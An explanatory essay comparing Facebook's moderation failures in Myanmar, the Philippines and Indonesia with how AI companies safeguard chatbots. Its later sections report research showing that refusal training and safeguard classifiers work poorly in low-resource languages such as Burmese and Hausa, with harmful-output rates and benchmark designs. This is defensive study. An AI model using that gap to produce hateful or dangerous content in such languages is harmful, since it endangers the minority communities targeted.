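# What social media moderation failures in Myanmar, the Philippines and Indonesia predict for AI safeguards

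## Background: the three countries, platform moderation and AI safeguards

Between about 2013 and 2019, Facebook failed to contain hate speech against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, political trolling for hire in the Philippines, and a trade in sectarian hoaxes in Indonesia. The company already had rules against much of this material and paid people to enforce them. Journalists, UN investigators and, in part, the company itself have described why enforcement failed. Companies that offer AI models to the public now do a broadly similar job. They write rules for a product that people use in many countries and languages, then enforce those rules with software and a limited number of human reviewers. Where the causes of Facebook's failures also apply to an AI company, there is some reason to expect similar failures.

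Content moderation is how a platform finds, judges, and removes or limits posts that break its rules. AI safeguards are all the measures an AI company takes to prevent harmful use of a model, from how it trains the model to which accounts it bans.

### The three countries

Myanmar came online late and fast. In 2012 only 1.1 percent of the population used the internet, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). The government opened the phone market to foreign operators in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million active users in a country of about 50 million people, and many of them used no other site. Hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom the state treats as outsiders, long predated this growth. In August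 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked security posts, the army carried out mass killings and mass rapes and burned villages. A year later, nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018). The UN investigators called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response slow and ineffective, though they left open how far posts had led to violence. On the day they released their findings, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages, including the account of the army's commander-in-chief, according to legal scholar Emma Irving's *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*.

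In the Philippines, paid professionals ran fake accounts on behalf of Rodrigo Duterte, then mayor of Davao City, who won the presidential election of May 2016 after a campaign that relied heavily on Facebook. Politicians from other camps hired such people too. After the election, pro-government accounts harassed journalists and opposition senators and defended Duterte's war on drugs, in which police and unidentified gunmen killed thousands of people. A paid team that runs fake accounts to shape political opinion is called a troll farm. Facebook uses a broader term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. The company removed a large pro-Duterte network on that ground in March 2019, almost three years after the election.

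Hoaxes in Indonesia drew on religion. In a speech in September 2016, Jakarta's governor, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, a Christian of Chinese descent, mentioned a verse of the Quran. A short clip with a misleading transcript spread on Facebook, and huge crowds marched against him. He lost the election in April 2017 and went to prison for blasphemy the next month. Later that year police arrested members of a group called Saracen, which they accused of producing hate material for money. Before the 2019 national election, false stories circulated that President Joko Widodo was a secret communist and that ships had brought in containers of ballots already marked for him. Riots followed the announcement of the result, and the government slowed down social media for several days. People paid to promote or attack a cause, politician or product on social media, known in Indonesia as buzzers, did much of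 the everyday work in these campaigns.

Four causes on Facebook's side contributed to these events, in different combinations. The company lacked people and software that could read the local languages, especially Burmese. It was slow at escalation, which means passing a warning to someone, inside or outside the company, with the authority and knowledge to act on it. It faced opponents who abused the platform for a living. It also sometimes worked under political capture, where those in power use pressure, law or close ties to decide which rules a company enforces and against whom.

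### How a platform moderates posts

Moderation starts with written rules, which Facebook calls its Community Standards. Until April 2018, Facebook did not publish the detailed version that its reviewers used. Among other things, the rules forbid speech that dehumanises people, or calls for their exclusion, because of their ethnicity or religion.

Proactive detection is the use of automated scanning to find harmful material before any user reports it. In its early years, Facebook waited for people to report posts they thought inappropriate and then reviewed them one by one, according to its *How We Review Content* (2020). The later, automated version has two parts, according to *How enforcement technology works* (2022) by Meta, the name Facebook's parent company took in 2021. One model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech. A second system uses that prediction to determine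 whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer.

Such software is very good at catching copies of something it has seen before. It has far more trouble recognising that a false headline has become true after somebody changes two words. If the company sets the software to act on weak evidence, it will remove millions of harmless posts. If the company requires near certainty, the software will miss a screenshot of a banned image. Removing or refusing legitimate material by mistake is called over-blocking. Meta publishes one measure of it, the share of enforcement decisions that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts this share at around 91 percent on Facebook, so roughly one in eleven decisions was a mistake.

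It is harder to find out how much the scanning misses, and the best-known statistic, Meta's "proactive rate", is misleading on this point. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines it as the share of the posts Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported them. If users put up 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 50, 49 of which its software found first, the proactive rate is 98 percent even though 950 posts are still there. Something like this seems to have happened. *Facebook, Telegram, and the Ongoing Struggle Against Online Hate Speech* (Crystal, 2023) compares the company's published rate of over 97 percent with an internal estimate from 2021 that it was removing less than 5 percent of hate speech.

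Users can still report a post that the scan misses. A user report is a complaint about a post or an output that an ordinary user files through the product. Reports go into a queue, where software or a person decides what to do about them. Meta says in *Detecting violations* that it has over 15,000 reviewers working in more than 80 languages. Many work for contractors. Former reviewers of Southeast Asian posts told Reuters that they had often judged 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, and that they were trained to leave doubtful posts up. Facebook replied that it set no quota.

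If the reviewer finds a violation, the company removes the post and may also restrict the account. The author can appeal a removal, and the person who complained can appeal a refusal to remove.

*A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (Human Rights Myanmar, 2026) describes a recent test of this whole chain. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the rights group collected 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international law to permit or require their restriction. It waited a month, during which 132 of the posts disappeared, and then reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts. Facebook removed three after the reports and 13 more after appeals, which left 84 of the original 232 posts (36 percent) public.

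The group found its posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so the sample was not random, and some users may have deleted their own posts during the first month. The group reported only posts that had stayed up for a month, and reports of newer posts might succeed more often. Even so, a complaint from an ordinary user in Myanmar appears to achieve very little once the software has failed to remove a post.

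Meta's moderation is also changing. In January 2025 Meta narrowed its scanning to illegal and very severe material. Removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, according to Meta figures compiled by Human Rights Myanmar. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside contractors and more on advanced AI systems, which it says work in the languages of 98 percent of people online. People will still make the final decision on appeals by users whose accounts Meta has disabled, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the AI systems run on large language models. Chatbots use the same kind of technology, so a weakness of language models in Burmese,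 for example, could now affect both platform moderation and chatbot safeguards.

### How an AI company safeguards a model

A chatbot user types a request, called a prompt, and the model writes a response that only that user sees, so there is usually no post. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the companies that have described their safeguards in the most detail.

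AI companies also begin with written rules, though shorter ones. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) counted just over three pages of rules for Meta's AI products and just over 1,000 words for OpenAI, compared with roughly 80 pages of Meta's Community Standards for social media. Carozza and Nossel both sit on the Oversight Board, the outside body Meta set up to review its content decisions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which also publishes a separate document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. But when a rule bans "disinformation" in one line, someone still has to decide what counts as disinformation in an Indonesian election.

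The next step is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), for example, describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning help for an attack, but to answer historical or factual questions about violence without operational detail. The two kinds of request are often hard to tell apart, and a model can over-block by refusing a student's legitimate question.

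Models do not always behave as they were trained to, so companies add safeguard models. These are separate models that label a prompt or a response as safe or harmful so that the company can block it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several of these at once, each checking for one kind of harm during the conversation. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam, for example, the system can add hidden instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a small set of cases, it stops the answer. A company can also downgrade the service instead of blocking the request. Anthropic at first did this to certain requests without telling anyone, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in June, in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their ...*, that it would now inform the people affected.

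Account monitoring is meant to catch misuse that looks harmless one message at a time. A single request for a cheerful comment about a mayor is ordinary, but four hundred from one account may come from a troll farm. Anthropic uses a method it calls hierarchical summarization, in which software condenses each interaction into a summary and then analyses the summaries together. Anthropic says this can reveal automated influence operations, among other things.

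Flagged conversations go to human reviewers. At OpenAI, they read the surrounding exchange and any pattern over time, then dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it for closer investigation. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* states that, for material that sexualises children, expert reviewers see only what a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) has flagged. If other categories work the same way, and a safeguard model reads a low-resource language badly (one with little digital text available for training models, however many people speak it), reviewers will never see the problems the model misses.

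The last step is a ban or, rarely, a report to the police. OpenAI closes the account and other accounts of the same person, and it notifies law enforcement when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. The total includes people who broke the terms of service or connected from an unsupported region, so it does not measure dangerous use. Like Facebook's proactive rate, it also does not show how much the company missed.

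### Which steps correspond

| Step | Facebook | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Long and detailed | Shorter, plus guidance on the model's behaviour |
| Prevention at the source | No counterpart | Refusal training |
| Automated check | Scans posts | Safeguard models check prompts and responses |
| Watching accounts | Looks for fake or linked accounts | Looks for patterns across conversations |
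| User reports | From anyone who sees the post | Possible, but few people see a response |
| Human review | Flagged and reported posts | Flagged conversations |
| Milder measures | Shows the post to fewer people | Steers the answer or downgrades the service |
| Penalty | Removal, account ban, report to police | Account ban, report to police |
| Appeal | By the author or the person who complained | By the banned user |

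Most rows match fairly well, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* reads almost like a social media platform's description of its own moderation, with headings for proactive detection, user reports, human review and appeals. OpenAI also runs a store where people share customised versions of ChatGPT and a feed where they publish what they have made. These parts of its business are platforms, and OpenAI can hide or delist content on them much as Facebook does.

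Refusal training is the major AI safeguard with no counterpart in platform moderation. An AI company can train its model to decline to write hateful posts, but Facebook could not train its users in Myanmar to do the same. Any prediction that ignores this advantage will be too pessimistic.

User reports are less useful to AI companies than to social media platforms. The people attacked in a hateful Facebook post can see it and complain, and so can local activists. When someone asks a chatbot for fifty hateful posts, only that person sees the reply. OpenAI accepts reports and notices from outsiders, but they normally see the text later, on another company's platform, with no sign of which model wrote it. Facebook relied on user reports in Myanmar because its software could not handle Burmese. An AI company with the same problem would get much less help from user reports, so the quality of its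 automated checks matters more.

### When a past failure supports a prediction

It is easy to find a resemblance between two industries and hard to prove it wrong. A failure at Facebook therefore supports a prediction about AI companies only if it meets three conditions:

1. Investigators have documented what caused it.
2. The same cause is present in AI companies.
3. Early cases of the failure are already visible in AI products.

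A moderation failure can support a prediction about AI safeguards only if its cause is known. Human Rights Myanmar found that Facebook had rejected most of its reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group filed them. A timer may have closed complaints that nobody had read, or staff may have handled them in batches, but the group could not determine the cause. Until someone does, the pattern cannot support a prediction. The shortage of Burmese-speaking reviewers is much better established, since Reuters confirmed it through former staff, internal messages and a company official.

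The second condition requires a specific cause. A human reviewer who has only a few seconds per post will make mistakes out of haste. A safeguard model does not get tired, so failures caused purely by haste should not carry over to AI safeguards, except where people have to review a backlog of flagged conversations.

The third condition guards against arguments that sound right and never come true, but it will also miss any failure that builds slowly and appears late. A prediction that fails this condition may still turn out to be correct, but there is not yet enough evidence to make it.

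Three countries and mainly one company are also a small sample, and it is skewed because these cases are famous for having gone wrong. Nobody has made a matching list of countries where Facebook had equally few reviewers and no disaster followed. The cases can show that a cause can produce a failure, and how, but not how often it does, so they don't justify putting a percentage on any forecast about AI.

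Ethiopia provides a partial check on whether Facebook's failure in Myanmar was bad luck. During the war in Tigray, which began in 2020, Facebook again could not moderate in most of the local languages. Crystal noted that by late 2021 it could monitor four of the country's 85 languages, and in June 2022 it approved all twelve advertisements containing hate speech that the campaign group Global Witness submitted. The same cause produced the same failure after the company had promised to do better, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation for Myanmar. The check is only partial because Ethiopia involves the same company and is another country that drew attention through a war. Other companies may behave quite differently, and worse. On Telegram, a messaging service with few rules, Human Rights Myanmar found 301 posts that met its standard for serious hate speech, but it could not run its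 test at all because Telegram did not tell it what happened to its reports.

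## Why Facebook could not read Burmese

In 2014 Facebook had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. Reuters learned this from Facebook employees' messages in a private chat group. A second Burmese speaker started in early 2015. Before that, most reviewers of posts from Myanmar spoke English. A former reviewer in Manila recalled that when the team found possible hate speech in a language it could not read, "we would say, 'I don't know the language'", and leave Facebook to solve the problem.

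### How many reviewers there were

The number of Burmese speakers working for Facebook rose to about four in 2015, as the company prepared for that year's election in Myanmar, according to Rio's *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (2020). By June 2018 about 60 people in Kuala Lumpur were reviewing posts from Myanmar for Accenture, an outsourcing company, and Facebook had three more Burmese speakers at its own offices in Dublin. That November Warofka, a Facebook manager, reported a total of 99 in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018). Three years later the company would say only that it had "over 100", according to CBS News' *Violent hate speech continues to thrive on Facebook in Myanmar*.

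| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| 2015 | About 4 | 7.3 million | About 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | About 60 | 18 million | About 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | About 20 million | About 202,000 |
| November 2021 | Over 100 | About 28.7 million | Up to 287,000 |

The user numbers are rough because many people in Myanmar have two or more accounts, and the 2021 figure is a marketing firm's estimate. Still, the ratio clearly got worse in 2015, when the phone boom brought in users faster than Facebook hired. It then improved about ninefold by late 2018, and may since have fallen back to nearly its June 2018 level.

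Facebook clearly had too few Burmese-speaking reviewers in 2015. Four people who each work forty hours a week cannot keep even one person on duty around the clock, so for part of every week nobody who could read Burmese was reviewing posts. It is harder to judge whether Facebook had enough in later years. Rio told Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon, in *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*, that Facebook had one reviewer for every 115,000 users worldwide. To match that average in November 2018, Myanmar would have needed about 174 reviewers instead of 99, and it presumably needed more than the average because it had just been through mass killings.

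But users per reviewer is a crude measure, because reviewers read only what somebody reports or software flags. In the third quarter of 2018 Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar. Former reviewers told Reuters they judged 1,000 items a day, and at that pace 60 people could have judged 64,000 in little more than a day. Even if they had to look at four items for every one they acted on, they would have needed less than a week. These estimates are optimistic, because that pace was rushed and the same people also dealt with nudity, threats and everything else. Still, they suggest that by late 2018 Facebook's main difficulty in Burmese had shifted from judging posts to finding them.

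The number of reviewers also doesn't show how well they knew Burmese or Myanmar. Around the time of the 2018 hearings, Facebook advertised for a "Myanmar Market Specialist" and listed Burmese as "ideal" rather than essential, according to Rio. One of its contractors required applicants to have the right to work in Ireland. This favoured emigrants, many of whom had left Myanmar under army rule, before most people there had used Facebook. Such a reviewer could read a post and still not recognise a slur that had become popular the previous year.

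People in Myanmar speak more than 100 languages besides Burmese. In 2018 Facebook would not tell WIRED whether it had reviewers for any of them, according to *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*. It said that when somebody reported a post, it worked with people familiar with the language. In 2020 Rio found that user reports were still the only way to get a post in a minority language moderated.

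### Two encodings, an English menu and a rainbow

Computers store text as numbers, and an encoding specifies which number stands for which letter. Nearly the whole world uses an encoding called Unicode, but over 90 percent of phones in Myanmar used a different one, Zawgyi, according to *Update on Myanmar* by Su (2018), a Facebook product manager. Telecom operators had adopted Zawgyi years earlier because it was the most convenient option at the time, a local technologist explains in Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode*.

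Zawgyi uses the same range of numbers as Unicode does for Burmese, but assigns them to characters differently. Text written on a phone that uses one encoding therefore looks garbled on a phone that uses the other, and a computer that receives only the numbers cannot tell for certain which encoding the writer used. Zawgyi also has several ways of storing the same word. A vowel can come before or after its consonant and the word looks the same on the screen. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* compares this to an English speaker being able to type either "cat" or "cta" and get the same word.

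This hardly matters to a human reader, but it is a serious obstacle for software. A filter that searches for one spelling of a slur will miss the others. A classifier, which learns from examples, has to learn each variant as if it were a separate word, and there were few Burmese examples to begin with.

Around 2018 Facebook began to convert all Burmese text to Unicode before running its classifiers on it. Its engineers trained a model on public posts whose encoding they already knew. For a new post, the model estimates whether its character codes are more likely to come from a Unicode keyboard or a Zawgyi one. If Zawgyi is more likely, a converter rewrites the text in Unicode. The method is less reliable for very short comments because they contain few clues.

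Myanmar was the only country with a large online population that had not settled on Unicode, so the Zawgyi problem predicts little about other countries or about AI companies. The timing of the repair may be more relevant. Facebook replaced a cruder converter with a system built on a free Google tool only after Myanmar had become a scandal, and about four years after foreign phone operators had started selling cheap connections there.

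Users might have made up for the weak software by reporting posts, but Facebook made this difficult. At first people could post in Burmese, but the menus, including the one for reporting a post, were in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak. Facebook later added Burmese menus with the help of volunteer translators, but people with Zawgyi phones still could not properly read help pages written in Unicode. Su acknowledged in August 2018 that users reported bad Burmese posts at a low rate, and blamed the reporting tools, the fonts and people's unfamiliarity with the rules.

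Culliford and Heath (2021), in *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally*, describe a defect that kept reviewers from seeing the text accompanying some reported photos and videos. A reviewer might see an ordinary picture but not the death threat written above it. Facebook fixed the defect in 2020, after repeated complaints from civil society groups in several regions.

Facebook's own figures show how little its software found. In the last quarter of 2017, the company found only 13 percent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before a user reported it. Rio applied that share to the number of removals a year later and estimated that Facebook had found no more than 2,000 to 3,000 posts a month itself, in a country with 18 million users. The share rose to 52 percent in the second quarter of 2018 and 63 percent in the third. Detection had improved, but a share of removals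 leaves out the posts that nobody found. In August 2018, Reuters and researchers at Berkeley still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims, some of which had been up for as long as six years.

Reuters also tried Facebook's feature for translating Burmese posts into English. One post from August 2017 urged readers to kill every "kalar" (a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent) they saw in Myanmar and leave none alive. Facebook translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company replied that it detected hate speech with a different system, so its classifiers may not have misread the post in the same way. But the mistake shows how poor its Burmese language technology was in general, and why an English-speaking employee could not rely on the translation feature to check a suspicious post. When the Myanmar government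 began to send Facebook examples of false stories in 2014, it had to translate them into English first, according to a consultant who arranged the contact.

### The removal of "kalar"

In May 2017 Facebook made the opposite mistake and removed large numbers of harmless posts. Its policy was sensible in principle. In *Hard Questions* (2017), Allan, then one of Facebook's policy chiefs, explains that the company had studied how the use of "kalar" was changing and decided to remove the word only when someone used it to attack a person or group.

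The characters that spell the slur *kalar* also occur in many ordinary Burmese words. A chair is *kalar htaing*, a split pea is *kalar pae*, a camel is *kalar oat* and a curtain is *kalarkaar*. Facebook took down posts with words like these, according to Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017). One man lost a post asking friends where he could get his back pain cured, because the Burmese for "cure" followed by a question word looks much like the slur. Another lost a post that criticised extreme nationalism. A writer who told friends that Facebook was deleting the word could not post, like or share anything for 24 hours. People soon began to write about sitting on chairs and eating split peas to see what would happen.

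Users assumed that a program was matching the characters and ignoring the surrounding text. Rio also describes it as simplistic keyword detection. Facebook never fully confirmed this. Allan admitted to "trouble enforcing this policy correctly", blamed the difficulty of understanding context, and wrote that the company had since got it right. A spokesperson later told Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon that algorithms pick out questionable words and human reviewers decide. If it also worked that way in 2017, the reviewers approving the removals could not read Burmese well enough to recognise the word for "chair", so either explanation points to a lack of language skill.

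Strict moderation often removes harmless posts, but Facebook removed posts about split peas and gained little from it. In August 2018, more than a year after the sweep, Reuters found that Facebook had still not taken down a 2013 post that used "kalar" about the Rohingya and called for people to fight them as Hitler had fought the Jews. If a company cannot read a language, adjusting how strict its filter is will not help much, because the filter is measuring the wrong thing.

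The sweep also hurt some of the local technologists who had been flagging dangerous posts for Facebook. WIRED reported that angry users blamed them for the policy.

More staff and better software did not end these mistakes. In September 2017 Facebook removed posts that documented the army's violence against the Rohingya. A person close to the company told Fortune (2017) that reviewers had found it hard to decide quickly whether a graphic image was meant to incite violence or to expose it. In October 2018 Myanmar Pressphoto Agency lost access to its page for nearly ten hours after it posted photographs of a rally by the anti-Muslim monk Wirathu, whom Facebook had banned. Rio saw a visible increase in such errors in the third quarter of 2018, when Facebook was hiring fastest and automating more. Facebook seems to have made more of these errors, at least at first, because it was removing more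 posts in a language it had only begun to understand.

### Why Facebook hired so few Burmese speakers

Lack of money is not a convincing explanation. Accenture's reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned about $850 to $1,000 a month, according to Reuters. At the higher figure, 60 of them cost $720,000 a year in wages, while Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion. At the same wage, 100 reviewers in each of 100 languages would have cost about $120 million a year, less than 1 percent of that income. The contractor's fees and higher wages in other countries would raise the total, but probably not beyond what Facebook could afford.

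Facebook more likely hired few Burmese speakers because it could grow in Myanmar without them. The former head of Telenor Myanmar, a mobile operator, told Reuters that offering free access to Facebook was entirely Telenor's own initiative. Phones came with the app already installed, and shop clerks set up accounts for a small fee. Facebook did offer its own free version, Free Basics, but only from 2016 to 2017. A company that has to win a new market usually hires people there, and those people learn what is going wrong. In Myanmar, other businesses did the work of winning users, and Facebook gained more than ten million in three years without employing anyone in the country.

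Outsourcing made it easy for Facebook to go without reviewers who could read Burmese. Accenture's project covered many Asian countries, so posts from Myanmar officially had reviewers even when nobody on the team in Manila could read them. In 2016 the project moved to Kuala Lumpur because Accenture expected to find Burmese speakers more easily there. It did find them, which is evidence against the idea that qualified people were too scarce. A Facebook official defended outsourcing as more efficient because such companies specialise in building teams quickly. But a contractor's reviewers, typically on one-year contracts, were in a poor position to tell Facebook that it had misunderstood a country.

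Facebook managed Myanmar from Australia and, from 2014, sent staff to visit about twice a year. It did not hire Myanmar staff for its own team until early 2019, according to Rio. There were respectable reasons not to open an office, and the best discussion of them is in BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned. BSR, a non-profit that advises companies, consulted around 60 people affected by or knowledgeable about the problem and visited Myanmar twice. Most of the outsiders it spoke to wanted Facebook to have staff in the country, but some feared that the government could then threaten those staff, or seize equipment, to make Facebook delete posts or hand over data. BSR also thought it unclear whether Facebook could have banned the army's leaders in August 2018 if its employees had been within the army's reach.

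This is a good argument against an office in Yangon, but it does not explain the shortage of Burmese speakers in Dublin, Manila or Singapore. In BSR's interviews, Facebook's staff and its critics agreed that enforcing the rules properly required Burmese people who knew the country's politics, religions and conflicts. Until Facebook had them, volunteers did much of the work. "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us," one interviewee told BSR, adding that local groups lacked the resources for it.

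BSR is a less useful source on how badly moderation had failed, because it did not carry out an audit or assess whether Facebook's policies worked in practice. Warofka summarised the assessment as finding that Facebook had not done enough before 2018, and news outlets treated it as a confession. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) disputes that reading and calls the report "anodyne". BSR does spend many pages on Myanmar's laws, history and low digital literacy, and it warns against overestimating Facebook's part in the violence. The staffing record Reuters assembled is stronger evidence of what went wrong inside the company.

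### What made the company hire

Activists had warned Facebook about Myanmar since 2013, but its hiring sped up only in 2018, after powerful people had criticized it publicly. In March UN investigators blamed Facebook for helping to spread hatred of the Rohingya. In April senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who promised to hire "dozens" more Burmese speakers and admitted that it was hard to deal with hate speech "without people who speak the local language". The American press covered both events heavily. A former employee told Culliford and Heath that the UN's findings prompted Facebook to add staff in vulnerable countries. One of BSR's interviewees thought instead that Facebook acted because an open letter from Myanmar groups had attracted attention. The events came within weeks of each other, so their effects cannot be separated.

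Facebook found Burmese speakers quickly once it wanted them, but too late to help the people the army had driven out in 2017. Their number rose from a little over 60 in June to 99 by early November. New job advertisements required fluent Burmese and an understanding of Myanmar's politics.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave American regulators and Congress internal documents known as the Facebook Papers. They show that by then Facebook sorted countries by their risk of violence and put Myanmar in the highest group, with Burmese as a "priority language". Its engineers had taught its systems Burmese slang for Muslims and the Rohingya. But in May 2020 an employee noted that nobody was using or maintaining an existing hate speech classifier, according to CBS News. Facebook also had no classifier for misinformation in Burmese that year.

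Other languages were in a similar or worse position. According to one document, a lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers left much anti-Muslim material in India unflagged. Facebook disputed this and told Culliford and Heath that it had added hate speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020. It conceded that it had none for Pashto, a main language of Afghanistan. In October 2021, Facebook had not translated its rules into about half of the more than 110 languages in which it offered its menus.

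The Papers contain some evidence that cost did play a part later. Platformer's *The tier list* describes a May 2019 note in which an employee wrote that Facebook was spending its budget for outside reviewers too quickly and would have to reduce capacity. The company planned to make it harder to report hate speech and to close some reports automatically. The employee defended this by saying that three quarters of hate speech reports concerned posts that broke no rule. That may be true worldwide, but in a language without working classifiers, a user's report may be the only way for the company to learn about a post.

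According to another note, Facebook needed about a year after making a country a priority to build hate speech classifiers and improve enforcement there. If the company waits for a crisis before prioritising a country, the classifier will usually arrive after the worst is over. Facebook told Culliford and Heath that it decided where to use AI based on the size of the market and the risk in the country. Considering risk should have protected small countries, but someone at the company has to recognise the risk early, which is difficult without people who can read what users there are writing.

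### Whether Indonesian and Filipino were better covered

Indonesian and Filipino use the Latin alphabet, so Facebook never had a Zawgyi problem in either language. Accenture also first ran its Asian review project from Manila, where it would easily have found people who read Filipino. Facebook did not publish how many reviewers it had for each language, and it declined to tell Culliford and Heath whether it set a minimum for each. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the ratio of reviewers to users in Indonesia or the Philippines with Myanmar's, but neither is likely to have ever been as low as four reviewers for 7.3 million users.

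According to Platformer, when Facebook planned how to protect elections at the end of 2019, it put Indonesia in the second of four tiers, which came with a team to monitor the network. By then the hoaxes and riots around Indonesia's presidential election that year were over. Platformer does not list the Philippines in the top two tiers, though this may only mean that it had no national election coming up.

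Better language coverage did not prevent failure in the Philippines or Indonesia. A reviewer fluent in Filipino would leave up a cheerful comment about a mayor, because nothing in the text shows that someone paid for it. A reviewer fluent in Indonesian could recognise that the story about shiploads of marked ballots was false, but Facebook generally showed false stories to fewer people rather than deleting them. From July 2018 it made an exception for falsehoods that could contribute to violence. The lack of language skill therefore explains why Facebook overlooked open calls to kill people, which anyone who knew Burmese could have recognised, but it explains much less about campaigns whose organisers hid who they were. Myanmar had some of these campaigns too. The army secretly ran pages of celebrity gossip and beauty tips and slipped propaganda in among them, and a Burmese-speaking reviewer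 who looked at one post at a time would have found most of the posts harmless.

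## How well AI safeguards work in Burmese, Tagalog and Indonesian

Facebook struggled in Myanmar because it employed hardly anyone who could read Burmese, and its software could not read it either. A large language model, by contrast, learns from text in many languages at once, so it can hold a conversation in Burmese even if nobody at the company that made it speaks the language. But a model learns to write and to refuse at different stages of its training, from different data, so it may write Burmese well enough to produce a hateful post and still fail to refuse a request for one.

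### How far safety training in English carries over

A model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it English. At this stage it will comply with most harmful requests in any language. The company then trains it to decline them, using example conversations and often a reward model, a separate model that scores answers so that training can favour the higher-scoring ones. Most of this material is also in English. The training works in Burmese only if the model treats a Burmese request as the same kind of request as the English ones it learned to refuse.

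In early models, safety training carried over only partly to low-resource languages. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found no gap between languages in how harmful models were before safety training, but a clear one afterwards. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for Meta's Llama 2. Safety training cut its rate of harmful output from 77 to 36 percent in well-resourced languages and from 80 to 57 percent in low-resource ones, a little over half the reduction.

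Reward models may explain the difference. They pick the better of two answers 63 to 66 percent of the time in well-resourced languages, but only 49 to 50 percent of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. A reward model that cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria, cannot train the main model to prefer good ones in that language. Lucas and colleagues therefore want companies to build in safety earlier, while the model is still learning from raw text. They admit that their key figures come mostly from one 2024 study and need replication. In that study, the share of harmful output from GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, rose from 1 percent in English to about 35 percent in low-resource languages. It was 34 percent in Javanese, which some 83 million people speak.

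Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the cause inside the models. They gave small open models harmful and harmless prompts in English and in four African languages: Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. While a model reads a prompt, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged this list over the harmful English prompts and subtracted the average over the harmless ones. The difference is the English "refusal direction". They then calculated the same difference for, say, Hausa, and measured how much of it pointed the same way:

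retained share = 100 × (English difference · Hausa difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference)

The dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the results. A share of 100 percent would mean that harmful Hausa prompts push the model toward refusal as strongly as English ones do. In Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, the share for Hausa was about 1 percent. With directly translated prompts, the share was below 10 percent in eleven of twelve combinations of model and language, and negative in six of those. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27 percent. Rewriting the prompts to fit local culture made little difference.

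The study did not measure whether the models refused, and a model could refuse in Hausa by some other internal route. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues instead that refusal depends on an internal signal that languages share. Oppong and colleagues think this does not hold for languages with very little training text. If so, both findings could be right. Indonesian has far more text online than Burmese, so safety training should carry over better to Indonesian.

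### A benchmark for Southeast Asia

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. With funding from Singapore's National Research Foundation, they built a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with known correct answers) for safeguard models in English and seven languages of the region: Burmese, Tagalog, Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese and Tamil. Native speakers wrote or checked all 21,640 samples, which consist of 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses.

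The samples come in three subsets. For the general subset, the team took 600 prompts and their responses from English safety tests, translated them with Google's translation software, and had native speakers correct the translations. Because the content is the same in every language, this subset isolates the effect of language.

The other two subsets concern local culture. For the "in-the-wild" subset, native speakers chose 1,338 local topics, such as festivals and taboos, and wrote safe and harmful prompts about them in both their own language and English. For the "content generation" subset, the team listed things that people in each country should not do, then wrote requests for articles or posts that encourage these things, explain how to do them or present them as acceptable. Four annotators judged whether each request was safe or harmful, and the team labelled it "sensitive" if there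 was no clear majority.

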